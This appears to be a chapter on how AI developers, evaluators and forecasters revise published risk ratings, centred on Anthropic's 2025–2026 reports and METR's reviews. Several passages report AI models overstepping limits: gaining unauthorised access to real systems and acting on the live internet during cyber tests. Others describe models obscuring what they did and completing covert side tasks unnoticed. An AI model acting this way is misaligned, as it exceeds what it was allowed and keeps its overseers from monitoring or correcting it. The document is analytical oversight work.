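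Augenblick and Rabin reached a different result with forecasts from the same project. In 593,218 probability assessments by 3,408 forecasters on 291 events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The recalculation used only the final forecasts, whereas the movement test uses the whole path. People may have overreacted to minor news along the way but underreacted to strong evidence, so that their final forecasts didn't go far enough. That would fit the pattern Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found elsewhere. Atanasov and colleagues also found too much volatility on average, though not among people who made small updates.

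Excess movement was fairly stable for each forecaster. Among the more active forecasters, its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. An organisation with enough forecasts could therefore identify people who habitually revise their forecasts too much or too little, even without knowing why.

Tournament participants received gift certificates for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and the most accurate appeared on a leaderboard. Every day's forecast counted towards the score, so updating late hurt their scores. None of them had to delay a product after raising a probability. Their final forecasts showed almost no sluggishness, which suggests that people can update well under such conditions, but volunteers who enjoy forecasting differ from a developer's staff in many other ways.

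### From slow revisions to motives

Forecasts can update too slowly even when no one has a reputation to protect or a past decision to justify. Augenblick and Rabin also tested the baseball website Fangraphs, whose algorithm estimates a team's chance of winning after each play from the results of similar situations over about ten years. Across 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. One possible cause is that the game had changed, making a late lead safer than the old results implied. An assessor who relies on the record of weaker AI models could update too slowly for a similar reason.

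Researchers can identify a motive more easily when they can compare cases that differ in little else, as Guenzel did with two kinds of takeover. From the order of revisions alone, they can tell that a forecast was too slow to reflect news, but not whether the forecaster missed the news, doubted it, or was afraid to publish a revision.

Even the timing of AI risk ratings is hard to test. Augenblick and Rabin proved that when forecasters publish only an expected value, any sequence of values could be likely under rational updating, unless the reader knows something about the range of possible outcomes. Verbal ratings such as "very low" have a similar problem.

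Published probabilities would solve that problem, but researchers would need many of them. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave new evidence somewhat too little weight. Their test detected the error 13% of the time with ten streams of forecasts and 63% of the time with 100. It more often detected forecasters who gave too much weight to their earlier beliefs, at rates of 38% with ten streams and nearly 100% with 100 streams. It almost never detected forecasters who started with the wrong probability and then updated correctly.

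The direction of rating changes is easier to study because it requires no numerical scale. If developers avoid reversals as credit agencies do, successive changes to their ratings should usually go in the same direction. But successive risk reports cover different models, so three increases in a row could mean that a developer was slow to admit a danger or that the danger grew three times.

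## How AI developers have changed their published risk ratings

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published five documents that rated the risk from misaligned models. The rating rose twice and never fell. The company may have been slowly catching up with the evidence, or its models may have been becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's stated reasons for the changes help to distinguish these explanations.

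### Misalignment: from "very low" to "low"

| Published | Main model in the analysis | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 (two documents) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

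Bowman and colleagues began the series with their pilot report. In February, Anthropic used almost the same words in a report on Opus 4.6 and in its company-wide risk report.

In April, Anthropic kept its risk rating at "very low" for Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than for its earlier models. It had seen earlier versions of Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, actively obscure what they were doing, though it did not think this made serious harm much more likely. A developer with only a few ratings to choose from can still publish a small update by qualifying the rating in this way.

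The August rise followed a series of incidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. In both sets of tests the models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic published the higher rating on 14 August, in a report whose coverage had formally ended on 15 July, so the company apparently let later news affect the rating instead of saving it for the next report.

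The rise also arguably came late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company said it had described both in earlier system cards. Someone who took those descriptions seriously might have raised the rating in April. But a tendency that appears in tests may not carry over to real systems. An assessor who thought in April that there was a one in five chance of it carrying over could reasonably have waited to raise the rating until it did.

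In August, Anthropic argued from eight claims that the risk was "very low", but rated it "low" because its uncertainty had increased. The claims included that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. Mowshowitz pointed out that the eighth claim already put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". If the overall rating includes that risk, it can't be lower than "low".

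Anthropic also changed what it was rating. Its February rating included catastrophes that might follow from a model's "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. By August the category excluded honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz noted. A narrower category should contain less risk, so under a constant definition the risk may have risen more than the one-word change in the rating suggests.

The models had changed too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic described the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as larger than the one between Mythos 5 and Model 2. More capable models and new incidents are enough to explain the rise, and a company determined to keep its old rating could have used its own argument for "very low". The misalignment ratings therefore provide little evidence of slow updating, although it's possible that they should have risen sooner or further.

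### The weapons rating

The clearest correction in this record came from Anthropic, which revised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after it discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' conversations.

The missing filters mattered because Anthropic could no longer argue that its best models were too weak to help someone acquire a biological weapon. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. Those with internet access but no Claude model scored an average of 25%, while those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, though every participant made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, which scored 0.91 on a long virology task, above the company's 0.8 threshold for requiring stronger protections. The February rating therefore depended heavily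 on the safeguards, and it was wrong for the months when some of them were missing.

Anthropic closed the gap in April. If it also discovered the gap then, it took about four months to publish a correction. The company used some of that time well, searching the conversations for signs of misuse before restating the rating. It could have published a provisional correction first, but it might then have had to change the rating again after the search.

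The Next Web and a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), both described the change as Anthropic downgrading its own verdict, although the rated risk had gone up. A developer worried about its reputation might expect readers to treat a higher risk rating as a lower grade in this way. Mowshowitz, however, was grateful for the disclosures and wrote that the company had not been obliged to make them. Anthropic's report also helped to make Mowshowitz less sceptical about the value of periodic risk reports.

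### The survey behind the February research rating

Anthropic's third rating covers the risk from AI that automates research and development. In February the company rated this risk "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from doing all the work of its researchers. The company's tests gave only limited support for that view. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher.

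The company therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6, with better tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR started reviewing this part of the report on 6 March and sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. In one version METR judged the report as it stood, and in the other it assumed that Anthropic would make certain changes. In May METR published a summary in which it endorsed the rating but not Anthropic's evidence for it.

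METR considered some of its objections to the survey more serious than others. It saw the coarse answer options as a significant problem and suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own trials with programmers had shown how hard this is.

METR considered the survey's leading wording and selective follow-up to be minor problems. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and one table of questions covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The follow-up involved only the five people who had first given an answer other than "unlikely", including the one whose missing answer Anthropic counted as a "no".

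Anthropic explained that the five people who gave high answers had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. That may well be true, and METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the high answers can correct those that were too high and miss those that were too low. If two of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Schultze and colleagues saw a similar bias in their escalation experiments, where people evaluated evidence in a way that favoured a decision they had already made. Here the cause could simply have been that people ask more questions about surprising answers.

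METR left its objection to the miscounted answer out of the second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the answer. It still advised readers to use the original version. The outside review was therefore expected to lead Anthropic to correct a statement about the evidence without changing the rating.

Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research. METR's other main objection, which mattered more in the autumn, was that AI can speed up research dramatically before it reaches that point. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction.

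### Research speed from February to November

In February, Anthropic's best estimate, held with little confidence, was that AI progress had been fairly steady over the previous year. By August it reported a clear acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic uses that doubling to judge whether it has reached its early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

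Readers disagreed about whether the risk rating had changed. The blogger wrote that automated research "stays" at "low", with less conviction than before. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in a table in its February report, but called it "low for the time being" elsewhere in the same report. The rating had risen by one step if "low" was a precise grade in August, but it may not have changed if Anthropic was using the word loosely in February.

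Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since February. Mowshowitz found the new version harder to understand but acceptable, and predicted more generally that developers would rewrite a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the reworded threshold doesn't fit that prediction well.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up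 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. On the same day, it published its own assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Most of the METR team concluded that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised if the speedup had been 1.3 or 3 times instead.

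This conclusion was based partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later acceleration look larger than it was.

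METR also relied on other evidence, but it could not publish most of what it found most informative because Anthropic considered it commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

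### Several different speed-ups

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

| When (2026) | What the estimate describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic staff's productivity with Opus 4.6, median survey answer | 2 |
| August | Anthropic's research, compared with the same research without AI | Below 2 in the public report; just below 2 and possibly above it in the private one |
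| October | Staff's own work with the best internal model, from informal polls | About 12 |
| October | Improvement of Anthropic's models, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 |

An individual's speed-up is usually larger than the company's. A researcher who can write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, or may try more ideas that don't work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, the company's models may not have been improving twice as fast. If progress depends equally on researchers' output and computing power, so that doubling both doubles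 the pace, then doubling only researchers' output would raise it by a factor of about 1.4.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's August statement also use different baselines. METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase since the earlier period to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached about 1.2 without the added help from AI, so that help made it about 1.7 times as fast. But AI was already helping in the earlier period. If AI had made progress 20% faster then, the pace without any AI would now be about 1.03, and AI would be making it about 1.9 times as fast.

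So METR could be right that progress had doubled, and Anthropic right that AI had not doubled it. Both figures are so close to the threshold that small differences in definition can determine whether each is above or below it.

### Prompt revision or delay

Anthropic's critics can point out that by August the company had written privately that it might be above a factor of two, but publicly gave only the lower side of its estimate. It also had benchmark results for models that outsiders could not see. Mowshowitz noted that the scores of public models alone are consistent with almost no change in the rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Eighty-eight days after the August report, and five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

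In August, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was below two, so "not yet" matched that estimate. The company began giving METR extensive internal data on 12 August, two days before it published the report, which suggests it was not trying to hide the acceleration. The estimates were also rising. Mowshowitz cited a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 system card in late September and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. Adding recent internal models then brought the figure to about 1.9.

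An assessor who is never late will still revise an estimate upwards repeatedly if the quantity itself is rising. Suppose the pace of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, growing by the same percentage every month. An assessor who published the correct figure each time would have reported about 1.3 times the original pace in February, 1.7 times in mid-July and twice the original pace in October. Nordhaus's test, which checks whether revisions predict later revisions, applies to repeated forecasts of the same outcome. These estimates are of the pace at different dates, so a series of increases in them does not indicate slow updating.

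This defence has two weaknesses. First, the threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects, so a predictable rise should count before it happens. In the example, someone who knew the trend in mid-July would have expected the pace to reach 2 about three months later. Second, although Anthropic didn't have such a clear trend, it could have publicly discussed the possibility of such a rise.

The pace may also have risen suddenly. METR's main analysis of the benchmark index compared progress before and after October 2025. If the pace jumped then and has stayed at the new level, it was as high in July as in October, so a rising pace cannot explain the later announcement. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

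The wording of the public report deserves more criticism than the decision not to declare the threshold met. If the best estimate is 1.97 and a typical error is 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high, which would reduce that chance, but not enough for readers to ignore it. Anthropic could have corrected the wording without changing the rating by adding that the figure might already be above 2.

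If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic's August determination was wrong when the company made it, rather than overtaken by later progress. Anthropic based its November announcement on expected progress, so it could say that it now met the threshold without withdrawing anything it had said in August. This may have accurately described its evidence, but it also spared the company from admitting an error. The documents show the order of events but not which of these considerations mattered to Anthropic.

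Outside reviews add further delay. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out 67 days after the August report, and METR's review of the research section took 83 days. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so an outside objection may arrive when the next rating is almost due.

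### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's most prominent rating of the summer was for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI accepted an immediate disadvantage by publishing this, which is evidence against the idea that developers always resist high ratings. But Astra was new and this was its first such rating, so OpenAI did not have to contradict anything it had already published about the model.

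An addendum to an existing system card would be a natural place for OpenAI to change a risk rating. But an addendum may only describe a new version of the model or report additional tests, so publishing one doesn't necessarily mean that a rating changed.

Google DeepMind states whether each model has reached its Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds in its safety policy. FutureSearch, a forecasting organisation, reported that the card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". A reader who saw "not reached" on several cards in a row could not tell from that rating whether the models were getting closer to the thresholds. Anthropic's qualified April rating was also only a phrase, but it gave more information.

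In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, while Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had not reached a similar one. Google's models may have been helping its researchers less, or its threshold may have been higher. Google may also have been less willing to declare a threshold met on the basis of expected progress. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

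### Ratings of models already released

No developer in these cases changed the capability rating it had given a model at release. The changes to Anthropic's misalignment rating came with newer models, and OpenAI rated Astra before releasing it. A systematic search of OpenAI's addenda and Google's model cards might still find such a change.

Anthropic's correction to its weapons risk rating raised the rating for a period when the models were already in use. The company had changed its assessment of the safeguards around those models, not of what the models could do.

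Developers do revise the documents that support their ratings. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the company to update the public text to resemble the later version. Anthropic did not change its rating of the model.

Developers may have little reason to re-rate an old model once a more capable one has replaced it as the main source of risk. Anthropic's periodic reports also cover older models, so it has a regular opportunity to re-rate them. In February it listed the protections for each of its main models, and several older ones still had the less extensive protections.

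A released model can still become more useful as people build better tools around it. Anthropic recognised this when it asked staff in a survey what Opus 4.6 might be able to do within three months if its tools improved. Repeating the question in May would have tested that forecast on the same model.

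## How evaluators and forecasters have changed their judgments of AI

Outside evaluators don't have to delay a product when they raise their estimate of a risk, but they usually need the developer's evidence to make the estimate. Forecasters mostly work from public information, so developers have little influence over them. Both groups' reputations depend on what they publish, and both changed some of their judgments in 2025 and 2026.

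### What ties METR to the companies it assesses

METR depends on AI companies mainly for access. Its home page lists five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. METR accepted free tokens but no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, which required the company's consent.

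In its four-company report, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its decisions. It challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to decline to review Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff, and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke.

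Secrecy limits which METR staff can question its judgments. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote about the November findings without seeing the unredacted report.

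### From a veto to redactions

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic changed during 2026.

| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Redact sensitive information, veto publication | METR reworded one minor point |
| May | Research section of the February risk report | The same | No redactions |
| October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Redact any part, veto publication | No redactions |
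| November | Research speed, and the research section of the August report | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about research speed |

In March and May, METR could tell the public at any point that a review was under way, so readers would have known something was missing if Anthropic had vetoed one. METR also said in both months that it wanted to replace the general veto with a right to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that the October review still came with a veto because METR had taken it on before Anthropic announced new arrangements.

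Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that METR is allowed to comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

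The right METR described in November was broader, covering any non-public information. METR had started that work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's three earlier reviews, but it removed far more from METR's work in November. For the earlier reviews, METR mainly read Anthropic's own risk reports, along with some supporting material. By November it had seen internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, so there was much more to redact.

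More access also makes it harder for outsiders to check why an evaluator changed its mind. METR could publish its new conclusion but not most of its reasons, and the experiments on audiences suggest that people trust a revision less when they can't see the evidence for it.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by mid-July. Because that finding was unwelcome to Anthropic, it is some evidence that METR can contradict the company. It doesn't resolve the concern that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, which would matter most if METR reached a conclusion Anthropic was determined to resist.

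### Two reviews, side by side

On 11 February, Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised the report, and on 4 March METR submitted two reviews for approval, one for each version.

The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), ends with a list of the differences. METR had dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and deleted a ninth item that private correspondence had already resolved. METR called an objection significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. In one of the two significant objections, METR said that Anthropic's argument had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when dangerous goals could plausibly arise in other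 stages of training too.

METR also recorded when private information changed its views. Opus 4.6 had done well on a test of whether it could complete suspicious side tasks without being noticed. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Readers could not have seen either change from a rating alone, because the two pointed in opposite directions.

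METR repeated the practice in May, when it dropped a significant objection about the miscounted survey answer and a minor one about wording from its updated review of the research section. The minor objection was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but Anthropic had left out "modest" when it reported the results.

On both occasions, METR told readers to rely on the original review, which contained more criticism than the updated one. If METR had mainly wanted to please the developer, it would have directed readers to the updated review.

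Most of the differences between the two reviews don't show METR changing its mind, because the reviews assess different texts. In May, METR promised a further review if Anthropic's published changes affected its opinion. The reviews are best read as a record of what Anthropic fixed in response to outside criticism. Such a record is easy to lose when a company quietly improves a document before publishing it.

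A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the original estimates from March 2025 beside a newer series based on more tasks, so readers can check whether a model's estimate rose because the model was better or because METR had changed the test. Readers could not make this kind of check after Anthropic reworded its thresholds.

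Keeping such a record up to date takes staff, and METR warns that it may measure some models late or not at all. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the measurements are also becoming more difficult.

### The finding that AI slowed programmers down

METR has had to revise its best-known result, which comes from a randomised trial it published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

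METR began a larger study the next month with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out that AI had no effect.

METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some would not join a study that might forbid it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that others withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, half of them take 30 minutes and the rest still take an hour, so AI cuts the total time by 25%. If the programmer withholds 30 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only 14%.

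Many programmers were also running several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task no longer measured their output well. METR decided to change the study's design.

METR was revising its 19% figure, not correcting it, since it still considered the figure accurate for the tools of early 2025. It published the new data even though they were unreliable and weakened a famous result. It could easily have waited for a better study, leaving the old figure as the only one available until then.

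The old study continued to circulate. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026), an automated summary of METR's work, repeated the 19% figure, although it specified that the figure applied to early-2025 tools. In *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor cited the study as a reason to disbelieve a system card in which power users of Anthropic's AI reported a median twofold gain in productivity.

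That contributor relied on the study's other finding, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR used it in the same way in its May review, to question whether Anthropic's staff could judge AI's effect on their own work. This use is easier to defend, because better tools could turn a slowdown into a speed-up without making people better at judging it. But the study measured the misjudgment only once, with 16 people, and that may have changed now that they have used AI for longer.

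### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has since moved his published dates both earlier and later.

| Date | Published judgment | Direction |
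|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | |
| November 2025 | "Around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty | Later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did | Later |
| April 2026 | Median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Earlier |

Each change had a different reason. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. By December the group, the AI Futures Project, had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The April change followed new METR measurements suggesting that time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. By then the group tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter.

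By the group's definition, an automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. This is an earlier milestone than AGI, so Kokotajlo had not returned to the original forecast, even though 2028 appears in both the first and last rows.

Press coverage of the later dates made errors of this kind more likely. In January 2026, the Guardian ran a story headlined *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The group replied that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, saying that the coverage contained substantial errors. It pointed out that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median forecasts had always been later.

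The most likely year for AGI can differ from the median year, which is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. If the forecaster later moves the median to 2030, the estimate has changed by one year, but a journalist who starts from 2027 will report a change of three. The authors share some responsibility for this confusion because they chose a memorable title that left out their uncertainty.

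In June 2025, a pseudonymous writer, titotal, had published a more technical criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which attacked the equations behind the dates. Lifland accepted some of the points and revised the model. The group could use this criticism to improve its work, whereas a headline about a delay mainly shows other forecasters what happens to people who publish a date and then change it.

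Kokotajlo moved his dates later twice and then, within four months after December, moved them earlier. That doesn't look like the gradual, one-way drift that Christiano worried about. However, three changes are too few to test for slow updating, and Kokotajlo may have moved too far each time. The original scenario seemed too fast in late 2025, but a year later Mowshowitz judged that events were several months ahead of it.

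These forecasts depend on the evaluators' work. The group relied on METR's time horizons, and in February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version of the group's model. An error in METR's measurements could therefore shift several published forecasts at once, and readers might mistake the similar changes for independent agreement.

### Forecasts before and after debate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, tested whether argument changes judgments about AI. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about evenly divided between specialists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The participants debated for months and had incentives to argue persuasively. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that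 the two groups hardly converged. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute then arranged a smaller debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%.

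Either stubbornness or good reasoning could explain these gaps. Many participants had probably met the main arguments before, and people should not update again on an argument they have already taken into account. The debates also produced few new facts.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Under the squared-error rule in Christiano's example, where lower is better, those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

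This gave everyone a reason to expect faster progress, but it did little to settle the dispute about extinction. The institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A sceptic could accept the point about mathematics and still estimate the risk of extinction at 0.38%.

A 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked forecasters in advance how new evidence would change their estimates. Forty-six experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

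Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that one had already done so in April 2025. The experts' earlier answers implied that they should then raise their risk estimate about fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. An expert could still object that the test was easier than it had sounded, or that the model's answers would be of little use in a real laboratory. But anyone who kept the 0.3% estimate would have to say so openly, because the 1.5% estimate was already on record.

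### Who expected less acceleration

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If these figures describe the same quantity, the increase METR found was three to seven times the increase Greenblatt expected. However, METR's estimate was uncertain enough that the true figure could have been 1.3.

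Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra thought that, taken at face value, it suggested much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* group, had projected.

The reasoning had three steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If better methods are the reason capabilities are improving twice as fast, the methods themselves must be improving about two to three times as fast.
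2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. That brings the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra considered the result very uncertain, but it was close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

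Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed Anthropic's suggestion that Mythos Preview had sped up its staff fourfold. Its author took this to mean that the AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. They thought this very unlikely, but promised to shorten their timelines radically if it turned out to be true. The LessWrong copy of the post gives a low-confidence guess that the real figure was about 1.55.

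Cotra's estimate of ten is for the same kind of speed-up. Anyone who accepted it would have to conclude that the condition had been met, and the author would then need to give readers a forecast with a much earlier date. The author could instead reject one of Cotra's assumptions, such as the equal importance of researchers and computing power. Either way, readers would know which disagreement to look into.

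Mowshowitz was less impressed by the surprise. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, and people inside the companies had been warning about it for longer. Mowshowitz wrote that a major update now was probably wise, but showed that the person had been mistaken before.

In the models of reputation, this inference makes experts reluctant to revise, and here a reader who approved of the revision drew it. The inference may also have been too harsh. Much of the evidence was confidential until November, and a forecaster who gives a reasonable estimate from public data hasn't made a mistake just because the private data support a different one. The public estimate of 1.5 is a better argument for the inference, since it was already above the top of Greenblatt's range.

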